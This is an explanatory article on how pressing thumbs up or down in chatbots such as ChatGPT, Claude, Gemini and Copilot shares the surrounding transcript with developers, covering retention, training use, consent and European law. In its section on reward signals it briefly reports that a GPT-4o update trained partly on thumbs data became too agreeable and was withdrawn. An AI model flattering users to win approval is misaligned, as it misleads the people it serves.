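# Thumbs up and thumbs down buttons as a way of sharing whole chat transcripts with AI developers

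## What happens when a user presses thumbs up or thumbs down

Most chatbots, including ChatGPT (made by OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic) and Gemini (Google), show thumbs up and thumbs down buttons under each answer. Pressing either button gives a thumb rating, which records whether the user liked that answer. With these three chatbots, it also shares the surrounding conversation with the company. Staff may then read the conversation, and the company may keep it for years and use it to train new models.

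A transcript is the full record of a conversation: the user's messages, the model's answers, and any files or settings stored with them. The context of an answer is everything the model was given to write it. A language model has no memory from one message to the next, so each time the user writes, the provider's software sends the model the conversation so far, usually with instructions from the developer that the user never sees. The context can therefore include text that isn't on the user's screen, and in a long chat it can leave out old messages, which the software may cut to stay within the model's limit. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta's research chatbot of that name combined the dialogue history, sometimes shortened, with notes from its long-term memory and passages from a web search before the model wrote its reply.

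In a 40-message chat, a user might upload a medical letter in message 3 and ask what it means, then move on to other topics and get a recipe from the model in message 40. If the user likes the recipe and presses thumbs up, the rating is about the recipe, but the transcript also contains the medical letter. The letter may have shaped the recipe, if it mentions an allergy or a diet, or it may have had no effect on it.

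### Two launches in 2022

Meta put BlenderBot 3 on a public website for adults in the United States in August 2022. In its announcement, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), the company said it was collecting feedback because the bot could still make rude or offensive comments. A thumbs down opened a list of five possible reasons, after which the bot apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better. Users could separately choose not to share the conversation by unticking a box beside the chat that read "Share your anonymized conversation to help AI research". By mid-November 31% of users had pressed a thumb at least once, but they had rated only about 4% of the bot's messages, according to *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023). When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, it also gave collecting feedback as a purpose and encouraged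 users to report problematic answers through the interface (OpenAI, 2022). The rules of OpenAI's *ChatGPT Feedback Contest* (2022) offered up to twenty prizes of $500 in credits for reports submitted through its feedback form by the end of December. OpenAI's release announcement does not describe thumbs buttons, but *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) documents them in ChatGPT as of May 2023, with a text window for comments and checkboxes for common faults.

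### From the button to the feedback record

Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* gives the fullest public account of the steps. A signed-in user clicks "Good response" or "Bad response" under an answer, and can then pick a reason, such as "Offensive / Unsafe", write a comment, and choose to include files or images from earlier in the chat. Users who add a comment then click Submit. Google receives the associated conversation as part of the feedback.

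Products differ in how much they send when a user only presses a thumb. Microsoft collects only the choice of thumb from Copilot users until they select Submit in the feedback pane. Google's instructions mention Submit only for users who add something to the rating. A user who presses a thumb and ignores the form may therefore send only the rating on one product but the whole conversation on another.

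The form is also where users are most likely to learn what pressing a button does. Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (2024) reported that Anthropic told users in the feedback dialog box that year that it might train on chats they rated. OpenAI also collects feedback in the Playground, a page on its developer site where programmers can try out its models. An organisation's members see a thumbs down button there only after the account owner has switched feedback on, according to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*. Pressing it gives them the option to share the conversation up to that point.

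The developer stores a feedback record containing the rating, any reason or comment, and whatever part of the transcript goes with it. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the record for users of its consumer plans includes the entire related conversation and the user's custom styles and conversation preferences. For business customers, Anthropic adds the model settings. Before using the record, Anthropic separates it from the user's ID, such as an email address. This step, called de-linking, does not by itself change the words of the transcript. In the 40-message chat, a patient's name would still be at the top of the medical letter after de-linking removed the account's email address.

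A feedback record can go to several places inside a company:

- Human review. Google has specially trained teams read feedback and the conversations attached to it, in some cases because the law requires it. A reviewer who opens the rating of the recipe may have the medical letter on the same screen.
- Debugging. A bad answer can come from the model, from a hidden instruction, from a failed web search or from a file that the software could not read. Microsoft gives faster repair of such problems, with specific information about what the user experienced, as one purpose of Copilot feedback.
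- Test sets. Developers can turn a conversation that went wrong into a test and run it on later models. OpenAI uses the data that its API customers choose to share to measure the quality of its models and to plan future evaluations.
- Training. Anthropic lists the training of models among the uses of feedback, next to research and the study of user behaviour.

Some uses of thumbs up and thumbs down feedback need only the totals, so nobody has to open a transcript. For example, before a general release, OpenAI gives a new model to a small share of users and compares the results with those of the existing model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists thumbs up and thumbs down feedback and usage patterns among the measures in these trials.

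### What changes when the provider already has the chat

A chatbot's answers normally come from a model on the provider's servers, so the company receives every message before the user rates anything. The provider also stores the chat so that the user can return to it. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a regular chat stays in the user's account until the user deletes it or a workplace policy removes it. In the example, the company had already received the medical letter at message 3 when the user pressed thumbs up at message 40.

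Pressing either button changes what the company may do with a chat it already has. It affects who may read the chat, because Anthropic by default bars its employees from users' conversations unless a user has agreed to share the conversation as part of giving feedback or designated staff need it to enforce the company's usage policy. It also affects how long the chat may be kept, since feedback records have their own retention period of up to three years at Google and up to five at Anthropic. Before the press, the provider may have been storing the letter only so that the user could reopen the chat, but the letter then becomes part of a record that the company may use for research and training. Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* recommends caution with health records when the user types or uploads them, which in the example happens 37 messages before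 the rating.

The size of the change depends partly on the training setting, which lets a user allow or refuse the use of their chats to train models. In ChatGPT this setting is called "Improve the model for everyone". According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, it is on by default for personal accounts on the Free, Plus and Pro plans, and a user who turns it off keeps all saved chats. If the setting is on, OpenAI may train on the 40-message chat whether or not the user rates the recipe, so the rating mainly adds a judgement. If it is off, a rating can make the chat available for training, because OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* allows training on the entire conversation associated with a rating even after an opt-out. OpenAI does not train on content from business accounts unless the organisation opts in.

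### How a rating can reach a model

Developers first train a chatbot's model to predict text from a very large collection of writing. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. For the original ChatGPT, OpenAI had people write sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and trained the model to produce answers like theirs.

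Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes several answers to a prompt, each answer gets a score, called the reward signal, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI combines reward signals from a variety of sources, covering among other things whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. How much weight each signal gets matters as much as which signals are included. If a developer adds a new signal and leaves the others unchanged, each old signal counts for a smaller share of the total.

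People cannot score every answer that a model writes during training, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people would judge each answer. It takes a context and an answer and outputs a number. To build ChatGPT's reward model, OpenAI sampled several answers to the same message and had its trainers rank them from best to worst.

Thumb ratings can supply the human judgements instead. Xu and colleagues combined BlenderBot 3 users' thumb ratings, and the reasons users picked after a thumbs down, with paid annotators' judgements to build a reward model, which they used to train a successor to the bot. In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs data to an update of its GPT-4o model, then withdrew the update within days because the model had become too agreeable.

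In training data of this kind, the thumbs up on the recipe could become one labelled example, with messages 1 to 39 as the context, message 40 as the answer, and "up" as the label. A reward model trained on the example would receive the medical letter as part of the context, even though the user was rating a recipe. A developer could cut the context down to the last few messages before training, but that would remove any information in the letter that had shaped the answer, along with the letter itself.

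### Other kinds of feedback and sharing

Several features look like a thumb rating but collect or reveal different things. Satisfaction surveys, with stars or some other scale, usually ask about a product or a whole session. Anthropic's survey in Claude Code, its tool for programmers, asks "How is Claude doing this session?" According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, a reply records the rating but none of the conversation. A follow-up question may then ask for permission to look at the transcript, which is sent only if the user selects "Yes". Anthropic also says it does not train on anything it collects through this survey. A company can therefore let users decide separately whether to share a rating and a transcript, much as Meta did with its tick box in 2022.

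Written bug reports, in which users describe a problem in their own words, include varying amounts of the conversation. Claude Code's feedback command sends Anthropic the full conversation history, including code. Gemini's general "Report a problem" form accepts a description and an optional screenshot.

A side-by-side choice shows the user two answers to the same prompt and asks which is better. Google occasionally does this in AI Studio, its site for developers, and calls it "preference voting". Cooper and Zafiroglu recorded that ChatGPT had a related feature in 2023. After a user asked for a new version of an answer, the interface offered a choice of better, worse or the same. Both answers in such a comparison share one context, so the difficulty of the question and the user's mood affect both equally. A thumb rating has no second answer for comparison, so a thumbs down may mean that the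 model did badly or that the user asked for something no model could have done well.

Anyone with a public share link from a personal ChatGPT account or from Claude can open the shared conversation. A thumb rating instead opens the conversation to the developer's staff and systems. Shared ChatGPT pages can include uploaded files, according to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, while Claude's leave out attached files, according to Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats*. A link to the 40-message chat could therefore show strangers the medical letter itself on ChatGPT, but only what the user and the model had written about it on Claude. Users can see and switch off their share links in their account settings, although copies that other people have already made remain.

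## How much of the conversation is shared

Pressing thumbs up or thumbs down shares a single question and answer, a whole conversation, or all of a user's chats from the past 24 hours, depending on the product. Providers set these limits in help pages and privacy policies, and often change the wording. Mistral AI, the French company that makes the chatbot Vibe (formerly Le Chat), put at least three versions of its privacy policy into effect between November 2025 and July 2026.

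### From one exchange to a day of chats

Mistral AI has the narrowest rule. As of June 2026, it used the rating together with "bits of your conversation (the input and output related to your rating)", according to Mistral AI's *Can other people view my conversations?* The output is the rated answer, but the extent of the input is less clear. Mistral AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025) defined input as any data the user provides to generate an output, such as a prompt. A model receives the earlier conversation along with each new message, so the input for a rated answer in message 40 could be message 39 alone or everything from message 1 onwards. The word "bits" suggests the shorter reading.

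It is also unclear whether pressing a thumb without adding a comment shares the rated exchange. Mistral AI's *Terms of Service for consumers outside of the European Union* (2025) allowed the company to use the associated input and output if a user only pressed a thumb. According to the company's *Do you use my user data to train your Artificial Intelligence models?*, as of November 2026, users authorise this by pressing a thumb and adding a comment.

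As of January 2026, when users submitted feedback on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs, Microsoft always received the prompt and the response. It could also receive any changes Copilot had made to the prompt, along with the response's citations, suggested prompts and interim messages such as "Working on it". Microsoft asked separately for permission to collect the chat history.

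In OpenAI's Playground, programmers who press thumbs down can share the conversation "up to that point". As of September 2026, OpenAI did not specify whether this means up to the rated answer or up to the moment of the click. Under the second reading, a programmer who scrolls back to rate an early answer would also share all the later messages.

For ChatGPT and Claude, the unit shared is the entire conversation. Anthropic used this wording for its consumer plans in June 2026 and for business customers in August. OpenAI used it in August and again in November, but only in a sentence about training, which does not define what else the feedback record contains. A version of the August page on OpenAI's main website, updated on 13 March 2026, had no sentence about thumb ratings in ChatGPT. Neither company sets a limit on length or age, so on a plain reading, a chat continued for months counts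 as one conversation.

How much Google collects with feedback depends on Keep Activity, the Gemini setting that saves chats to the user's account and allows Google to train on them. As of April 2026, Google generally adds the "associated conversation" to the feedback. If Keep Activity is off, Google collects context that helps it understand the feedback, "including the last 24 hours of your chats", according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), as updated on 10 August. The plural "chats" suggests that this includes separate conversations, so a user who rates a recipe in the evening could also share a chat about a job application from that morning.

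When Keep Activity is off, Gemini uses the last 24 hours of the chat as context for its answers, so the 24-hour feedback window covers at least the period the model had to work with. The window is not a strict upper limit, because the word "including" allows for older material. One rating can share several chats, which may surprise users who have turned Keep Activity off. Leaving it on already allows Google to use saved chats for training, whether or not the user rates anything.

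### Files, connected apps and hidden instructions

Besides typed messages and uploads, a conversation can contain material from connected apps, which are outside services, such as Google Drive, that the user has allowed the chatbot to read. The context can also include hidden instructions from the provider or from the user's own settings.

Anthropic includes "any content" of the conversation, which on a plain reading covers uploaded files. OpenAI includes uploaded files when a programmer shares a Playground conversation. For ChatGPT, OpenAI lists images and files among the content it may use to improve its models, depending on the user's settings. It does not say whether the "entire conversation" includes uploaded files when a user who has turned training off presses thumbs up or thumbs down.

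Google's account of files is inconsistent. At the top of its April 2026 instructions, Google says it collects uploaded files and images with the feedback, but a later step lets users choose whether to include earlier files. "Included content" could therefore mean everything in the chat or only what the user chose to attach. In the August notice, Google mentions no such choice for people with Keep Activity off, and it lists uploads and data from connected apps among what it collects from the last 24 hours of chats.

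If the user agrees, Microsoft may also collect files and other content that Copilot used to write the response, even if the response did not show or cite them. Where possible, the feedback pane has links for previewing this material before submitting it. Microsoft may ask for log files too, which are technical records of what its programs did. These can contain the content of the user's files, as well as a name, an email address or an IP address.

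Providers differ most in what they collect from connected apps. Anthropic leaves out raw content from connectors, its name for links to outside services, unless that content has been copied directly into the conversation. This exclusion also covers content from servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI models to tools and data. Google collects the personal content that Gemini got from connected apps. A Google Drive document could therefore be sent with a rating in Gemini but left out of one in Claude.

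Mistral AI moved closer to Google's position in 2026. Its policy of 27 July expanded the definition of input to include data from services the user has connected, according to a text comparison by ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms. The definition of feedback still included the "associated Input and Output". Under these definitions, the record of a rating can include an email or calendar entry that Vibe fetched to write the answer.

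Only Microsoft's list of what a user may agree to share includes the complete prompt that its software sent to the model, including Microsoft's own proprietary text. Anthropic's feedback records include custom styles and conversation preferences, which are the user's instructions about how Claude should write and behave. Anthropic does not mention the instructions it writes itself, but it already has those, so leaving them out of the record makes no difference to the user's privacy.

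The user's own standing instructions are more sensitive. Someone might tell a chatbot once, in its settings, that they have coeliac disease, so that every recipe leaves out gluten. That instruction can affect answers without appearing in the chat. OpenAI and Google both let users save such instructions, but their rules on ratings do not mention them. Google does add "related data" to the feedback, a phrase it uses elsewhere for the language, device type and location information that it keeps with chats its reviewers have read.

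### Chatbots without a clear rule

Meta AI, Grok, DeepSeek, Perplexity and the consumer version of Microsoft Copilot all collect feedback, but the companies do not specify how much of the conversation is shared with a rating when they describe it.

Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, found that Facebook's privacy policy now counts prompts, responses, requested actions and feedback as interactions with Meta's AI. When a business uses Meta's AI to answer customers, Meta (2025) tells those customers that it may use their feedback and messages to improve the technology. Neither description specifies which messages belong to which rating.

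xAI, which makes Grok, collects "Feedback Data" when a user rates an answer with the thumbs icons, according to its *Privacy Policy*. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* quotes the 2025 wording, which refers readers to the terms of service for the definition of feedback and does not mention the surrounding conversation. In May 2026, the policy also listed Grok conversation history among the data xAI collects, according to ConductAtlas. xAI can therefore have the whole chat even if the user never rates an answer.

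The Chinese company DeepSeek lets users like or dislike an answer. Its *Terms of Use* (2026) describes this as feedback about the output but does not specify which messages are sent with it. In early 2025, DeepSeek's policy grouped prompts, uploaded files, feedback and chat history as "User Input", according to BGR. DeepSeek's *Privacy Policy* (2026) still lists User Input among the data the company uses to improve its technology. If that category still includes chat history, DeepSeek has little need for a separate rule about ratings.

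Perplexity, an AI search service, puts thumbs buttons and a separate "Report feedback" command under its answers, according to its *What is a Thread?* Perplexity uses feedback reports to improve its service, and users can opt out of having their search data used to improve its models. In *How can I report incorrect or inaccurate answers?*, Gomez asks users reporting wrong answers to include the web address of the query, a description of the error and the result they expected. Reports apparently don't always include the conversation, at least when users send them by email.

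As of August 2026, Microsoft told users of consumer Copilot to give feedback through the settings menu or a flag icon under the answer. Microsoft did not specify in those instructions what it receives with the feedback. Its detailed list of what it receives through Microsoft 365 Copilot applies to its office programs, not to consumer Copilot.

### The rules side by side

In this table, "not stated" means the provider does not specify the item in its description of ratings. The dates are those of the versions in force or online at the time.

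| Product and date | Rated answer | Earlier messages | Later messages | Uploaded files | Connected-app data | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, consumer plans (June 2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if written before the press; otherwise not stated | Yes, as "any content" | Only if copied into the chat | User's styles and preferences; Anthropic's own not stated |
| Claude, business plans (August 2026) | Yes | Yes | Same as consumer plans | Yes, as "any content" | Only if copied into the chat | Same, plus model settings |
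| ChatGPT, personal accounts (November 2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if written before the press; otherwise not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI Playground (September 2026) | If the user agrees | If the user agrees | None after the press | If the user agrees | Not stated | Not stated |
| Gemini, general rule (April 2026) | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Unclear: collected in one passage, optional in another | Yes | Not stated |
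| Gemini, Keep Activity off (August 2026) | Yes | At least the last 24 hours, across chats | Yes, if written before the press and within 24 hours | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (January 2026) | On Submit | Optional | Not stated | Optional | Optional, if Copilot used it | Optional; Copilot's changes to the prompt may always go |
| Vibe (June to November 2026) | Yes | Unclear | No | If part of the input | If part of the input | Not stated |
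| Meta AI, Grok, DeepSeek, Perplexity, consumer Copilot (various dates) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

### The medical letter on three products

Suppose that in the 40-message chat, the model explains the medical letter in message 4, and the user later asks for a dinner recipe in message 39 and gives the recipe in message 40 a thumbs up.

In Claude, Anthropic stores the uploaded letter, the explanation and the recipe. If Claude had fetched the letter from Google Drive through a connector, Anthropic would not store the raw letter. It would still store message 4, which is part of the conversation, so if Claude had explained the diagnosis in that message, Anthropic would receive the diagnosis without the letter.

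Under Gemini's general rule, the feedback also includes message 4. It may include the uploaded letter too, depending on which of Google's two statements about files applies. If Gemini had found the letter through a connected app, Google would collect that content. With Keep Activity off, Google collects a letter from the same day because it falls within the last 24 hours, but one from two days earlier falls outside that window. Google still has the older letter, because it keeps these chats for 72 hours. Gemini could not have fetched the letter from Google Drive, since Google's office apps do not work with Gemini while Keep Activity is off.

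A user might ask Microsoft 365 Copilot for a recipe when it has access to a letter that mentions a nut allergy. If the user presses thumbs up and closes the feedback pane, Microsoft receives only the rating. If the user selects Submit, Microsoft also receives the request and the recipe. It receives the letter only if the user agrees to send additional content or log files that contain it. Submitting could still reveal the allergy without the letter, since Copilot's response might mention it as the reason for leaving out nuts.

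### Where the definitions run out

The phrase "entire conversation" is ambiguous when a user continues the chat after rating an answer. If someone rates message 40 and then writes 20 more messages, the provider could keep only the chat as it stood at the time of the rating, or it could include the later messages too. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI specifies which it does. Mistral AI's public share links leave out anything the user adds after sharing. Its rule for ratings doesn't mention later messages, but they cannot be part of the input that produced an earlier answer.

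Under the wording for Claude and ChatGPT, rating an old answer also shares the messages that came after it. If the user scrolls back from message 40 and presses thumbs down on message 10, the developer receives messages 11 to 40 with the rating, even though they did not exist when the model wrote the rated answer. Some of these later messages may explain the rating, for example if the user discovered in message 30 that the earlier answer was wrong.

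In some chatbots, editing an earlier message starts a new branch of the conversation and can hide the old one, which the software may keep. Suppose a user uploads the wrong medical letter in message 3, edits the message to replace it, and continues. The first letter had no part in the recipe in message 40, because it was not in that message's context, so a provider investigating only the recipe would not need it. The published rules for Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini do not mention branches, so it is unclear whether the "entire" or "associated" conversation includes the abandoned letter.

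A shared transcript can also contain facts from other chats. Gemini's Memory feature uses past conversations to personalise answers, and Google warns that these can include sensitive information. If a user discussed a nut allergy last month, Gemini might leave nuts out of today's recipe. If Gemini mentions the allergy in its answer, the allergy becomes part of the transcript and is shared with the rating. If it uses the fact without mentioning it, Google's rule does not specify whether the remembered note is shared too. Anthropic promises not to combine feedback with the user's other conversations. That rules out attaching last month's chat, but a fact from that chat would still be shared if Claude had repeated it in the rated one.

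Long agent sessions make the definition harder to apply. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, such as running commands, opening files and reading web pages. The results of each step usually go into the model's context, so one short request can produce many pages that the user never reads. A thumbs up or down on the final answer might share only the request and the answer, or also everything the agent read.

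OpenAI has a separate setting for its coding agent, Codex, that controls whether OpenAI may train on additional context from the user's Codex environments, the workspaces where the agent works. Changing the main ChatGPT training setting does not affect it. OpenAI does not specify whether rating a Codex answer overrides a refusal to share this extra context. Anthropic's exclusion covers content from connectors and MCP servers, but it does not clearly cover files that Claude Code opens directly on a user's computer. Anthropic may also use data from Claude for Chrome, its browser tool, if the user allows training, but its rule on ratings does not mention that data.

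Google's agent feature, Gemini Spark, can use a remote browser and a remote computer. The data from a browser session can include the contents of web pages and the cookies that keep a user logged in to websites. Google applies its general privacy notice to this data, but does not specify in its rule on feedback whether the browser session is part of the "associated conversation". Microsoft is more specific about Copilot: the optional content samples can include anything Copilot used to write the response, even if the user was not shown it.

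The transcript may also contain details about people who never used the chatbot. The medical letter might belong to the user's mother, and it would probably name her doctor too. None of the rules on ratings excludes other people's information, but several providers make the user responsible for having permission. Mistral AI's 2025 terms require users to have any necessary permission from third parties before they enter material, and DeepSeek's terms are similar. Organisations that share data from OpenAI's developer platform confirm that they have the appropriate permissions, and OpenAI asks them to leave out sensitive and confidential information.

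These requirements apply when the user enters or shares the material, and they do not remove names from the feedback record afterwards. De-linking does not remove names either. Mistral AI's promise to "de-identify the conversation from you" refers only to the user.

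## Whether a click amounts to permission

OpenAI may train on a rated ChatGPT conversation even if the user has turned off "Improve the model for everyone". Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) are worded more firmly, and under them the company "will" train on material that a user gives feedback on, even after an opt-out. Anthropic also makes this exception for business customers, whose chats it otherwise leaves out of training by default. Google does not train on new chats while Keep Activity is off, "unless you choose to send Google feedback".

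Pressing the buttons is optional under Anthropic's terms, but there is a dispute over what a press permits. A user might be agreeing to let staff read the chat, to let the company train on it, or only to share an opinion of one answer.

Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2024), the company did not train on users' private material unless they gave feedback on it or Anthropic's safety systems flagged it. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes Anthropic's announcement in late August 2025 that it would train on consumer chats unless users switched this off. The change took effect on 8 October, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, and the feedback exception stayed. Pressing a feedback button, which used to make an exception to the company's own promise, can now override a choice that the user made in the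 settings.

### The argument for permission

The case for treating a press as permission has four premises:

1. By pressing, the user means to tell the developer something about the answer.
2. The developer cannot judge the answer without the conversation.
3. The developer discloses that a press shares the conversation.
4. A specific act can make an exception to a standing refusal.

If all four are true, the user has knowingly sent the chat to the developer, and the earlier refusal does not prevent the click from counting as permission.

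### What the user means by pressing

The buttons are separate from the message box, so pressing one looks like sending a message to the company, not to the model. But the user may only mean to rate one reply. Someone who presses thumbs up under the recipe in message 40 likes the recipe, and may have forgotten that message 3 of the same chat, which is also shared, contains a medical letter.

A defender of the rule can reply that people often send more than they have in mind, and that someone who forwards an email with a long thread underneath has still sent the thread. But the sender of an email can scroll down and see what they are about to send. Although a chatbot user can reread the chat, nothing in it shows that pressing a thumbs button will share it.

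It is also unclear what counts as feedback. The Key Discussions blog post *Don't even "Dismiss" the "How is Claude doing this session?" prompt* raises the question of whether a user who starts the next message with "Good job. Now…" has given feedback. OpenAI offers the thumbs only as an example of feedback. Anthropic includes "ideas and suggestions for improvement" in its definition, but its clause about storing the related conversation mentions only ratings. Typed praise is also weaker evidence than a click that the user wants to reach the developer, because it goes to the model as part of the task.

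### Reading a chat and training on it

Developers often need the earlier messages to find out what went wrong with an answer. This is a good reason to let staff read them, but it does not by itself justify using them for training. If the software misread an allergy in the medical letter, an engineer could find the fault in the transcript and fix it without adding the letter to any training data.

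Training on a rating also requires context, because a reward model learns little from the label "up" without the answer and the messages that led to it. But this only shows what a developer needs once it has permission to train on the rating. A medical researcher who can't do a study without patients' records still has to establish a right to use them.

The need for context also limits what pressing a button should share. It justifies sharing the input the model had when it wrote the answer, but it doesn't clearly justify sharing later messages or a separate chat about a job application that falls within Google's 24-hour window. Such material can sometimes explain a rating, but the developer would have to make a separate case for sharing it.

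### What users can find out

All the companies above publish the rule. OpenAI puts it in the questions and answers at the end of its guide to ChatGPT's data controls. The instructions for turning off "Improve the model for everyone" come much earlier and do not include it. They do include another exception, under which OpenAI may use content from sessions in Daybreak, one of its Trusted Access programmes for more sensitive work, to improve its models even when the setting is off.

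A notice on the feedback form is more useful, because users see it while deciding whether to share. OpenAI's instructions for developers include a picture of a form with a note that the company may use the current chat to train its models. Axios reported in 2024 that Anthropic had put a similar notice in its feedback dialog. But if the form opens only after the user clicks a thumb, the notice comes too late unless the click alone sends nothing. Anthropic's terms tie storage of the conversation to the rating and do not mention submitting a form.

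General assurances can also give users the wrong idea. Anthropic tells users in *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* that "you maintain full control" and that they can change their privacy settings at any time. Further down, it lists material that users provide through the thumbs buttons as a separate ground for training. The two statements are consistent if choosing not to press the buttons counts as control, but many readers would take "control" to mean the privacy setting.

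Only some users have worked out the rule. In *Thumbs up/down appear = Conversation used for training?*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, o.auth described moving from a ChatGPT Teams account, which had no thumbs buttons, to a Pro account, which did. The user had switched training off and worried that the buttons meant OpenAI was training on the chats. Another user replied that the buttons stay visible with training off and that OpenAI would not train on the data unless the user sent feedback. The reply was broadly right, but its writer had inferred it from OpenAI's rules for developers. The user who wrote the Key Discussions post had found the ChatGPT rule, quoted it, and stopped pressing the buttons.

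People who write about privacy settings are probably more careful than most, and a few posts are not enough to show how many users know that pressing the button shares the chat. A good test would be to ask people right after they press it what they think they sent, and compare the answers of those who saw a notice on the form with the answers of those who did not.

### Exceptions to a refusal

People often make exceptions to their own refusals. Someone who has told a shop never to phone can ask for a call about a broken fridge without withdrawing the general refusal. OpenAI's rule works the same way, because clicking thumbs up or down releases the rated conversation but leaves the training setting off for other chats.

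The comparison fails because the chatbot user did not ask for what they had refused. The shop's customer had refused phone calls and then asked for one, whereas the chatbot user refused training and then gave an opinion of a recipe.

Defenders can answer that the terms connect a click to permission, and that users who dislike this need not press the button. Mistral AI asks users to "refrain from providing feedback" if they do not want the company to use it. But a user who has refused training cannot use a thumbs down to report a dangerous answer without releasing the conversation for training. The people who care most about privacy would therefore be the least likely to report faults.

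A user's click also cannot override someone else's refusal. If the transcript includes a medical letter belonging to the user's mother, the click does not mean that she has agreed to share it. Like other providers, Anthropic makes users responsible for having the necessary rights. Its terms also require users to cover losses the company suffers because of their feedback.

Together, the premises give good reason to let staff read the chat, provided the user saw a notice before sending it. They support training on it only if the notice mentioned training. A user who has already refused training can reasonably expect to be asked about it separately.

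### How the design of the button changes the answer

Users have the least chance to notice what they are sharing when a single press sends the transcript. A Submit button adds a second step, so they can still back out after reading the form. Microsoft uses this design in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

A second step helps less if the form opens with sharing already selected. In *Copilot Chat and "like" and "unlike" feedback*, a post on Microsoft's community forum, KaiStenberg complained that the default in Copilot's feedback was "Yes", although the file contextData.txt could contain a company's classified information. KaiStenberg thought the default should have been "No" and had found no way to change it. Meta's 2022 chatbot also had its sharing box ticked by default. In both cases, users who overlooked the option shared more than those who read it and declined.

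Claude Code has the clearest separation. It has three routes for feedback, which Anthropic describes as follows:

| Route | What Anthropic receives | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Session survey | The rating only | Ruled out |
| Follow-up question, if the user selects "Yes" | The transcript, the transcripts of any subagents and the raw session log | Ruled out |
| The `/feedback` command | The full conversation history, including code | Not ruled out |

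Before uploading a transcript through the follow-up question, the software removes text that matches known patterns for API keys and other passwords that programs use, but it leaves in source code and the contents of files. Users can therefore send more material this way than through an ordinary thumb rating, though Anthropic is allowed to do less with it. They can help the company find a fault without agreeing to training. Answering doesn't change their training setting, however, so Anthropic may still train on the session if that setting is on.

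The `/feedback` command is closer to the thumbs buttons. Anthropic describes the command's purpose as improving products and services. For business customers, it says more explicitly that it may train on chats and coding sessions when someone reports feedback or bugs. Users can also choose to make their report public by opening an issue on GitHub, a website where programmers share code.

Even this design can confuse people. The Key Discussions author selected "Dismiss" in the survey and saw a message, for about two seconds, that seemed to thank them for the feedback and for helping improve Anthropic's models. The author concluded that dismissing the survey might share the whole session. But according to Anthropic's documentation, "Dismiss" records a rating and sends no transcript. The author had applied the published rule for the thumbs buttons to a similar-looking survey.

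### Incognito and temporary chats

Private modes make the question harder, because the company has made a promise about the chat itself. Anthropic tells consumers that it does not use incognito chats to improve Claude, even if they have allowed training on their other chats. Its rule on thumb ratings, which appears immediately below, allows training. Anthropic does not explain which rule applies when a user rates an answer in an incognito chat. Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* repeats the promise not to train and does not mention feedback.

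The common approach of letting the more specific rule win does not settle this conflict, because the feedback rule is more specific about what the user did and the incognito rule is more specific about the kind of chat. A user who opened a special mode to keep a conversation private would reasonably expect it to stay private. Anthropic could answer that the user then chose to send feedback.

OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* contains a similar promise, which applies "while it remains temporary". The only way it mentions to end that status is saving the chat, which then follows the account's training setting. Pressing a thumbs button doesn't save the chat, so on a plain reading the promise still holds afterward. But OpenAI's feedback rule makes no exception for temporary chats. Users cannot turn Claude's incognito chats into regular chats, which removes one complication.

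Google comes closest to an answer. It states unconditionally that it does not train on temporary chats. In the next sentence, it makes the same promise for chats with Keep Activity off, but only if the user does not submit feedback. The contrast suggests that submitting feedback does not allow Google to train on a temporary chat. But Google gives processing feedback as one reason for keeping both kinds of chat, and temporary chats may also fall within the 24-hour window that applies with Keep Activity off. If they do, someone who uses a temporary chat in the morning and rates a different chat in the evening could send Google both.

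Providers could settle whether a click amounts to permission by adding one sentence to the help page, or they could leave the buttons out of private chats. Until they do, users can be sure that the promise holds only if they don't rate answers in those chats.

### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for any use of personal data, and consent is one of the six it lists. The regulation defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" sign of the person's wishes, given through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count. A company that relies on consent must be able to show that the person gave it, and must make withdrawing it as easy as giving it.

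Pressing a thumb is clearly an action, so it meets that part of the test for consent. Whether the consent is informed depends on what the user saw beforehand. The requirement that consent be specific is harder to meet, because one press can cover human review, research and training. In its 2020 guidelines on consent, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, advises companies with several purposes to ask about each one separately. Claude Code's follow-up question comes closer to this than a single press that covers every purpose.

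Companies can avoid these conditions by choosing another basis, and several have. Google relies on consent for a few features, such as Memory and the use of voice recordings to improve its services, but it relies on "legitimate interests" to use other Gemini data, including feedback, to improve its services and models. Anthropic gave the same basis for training on feedback in its May 2024 privacy policy, which it has since replaced. In a privacy policy from when Vibe was called Le Chat, Mistral AI relied on legitimate interests to use feedback for product improvements other than training.

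The word "permission" in a help page may therefore have nothing to do with legal consent. In the 2024 policy, Anthropic described using chats for training when users submit feedback "and provide us permission", but its table of legal bases listed legitimate interests for training.

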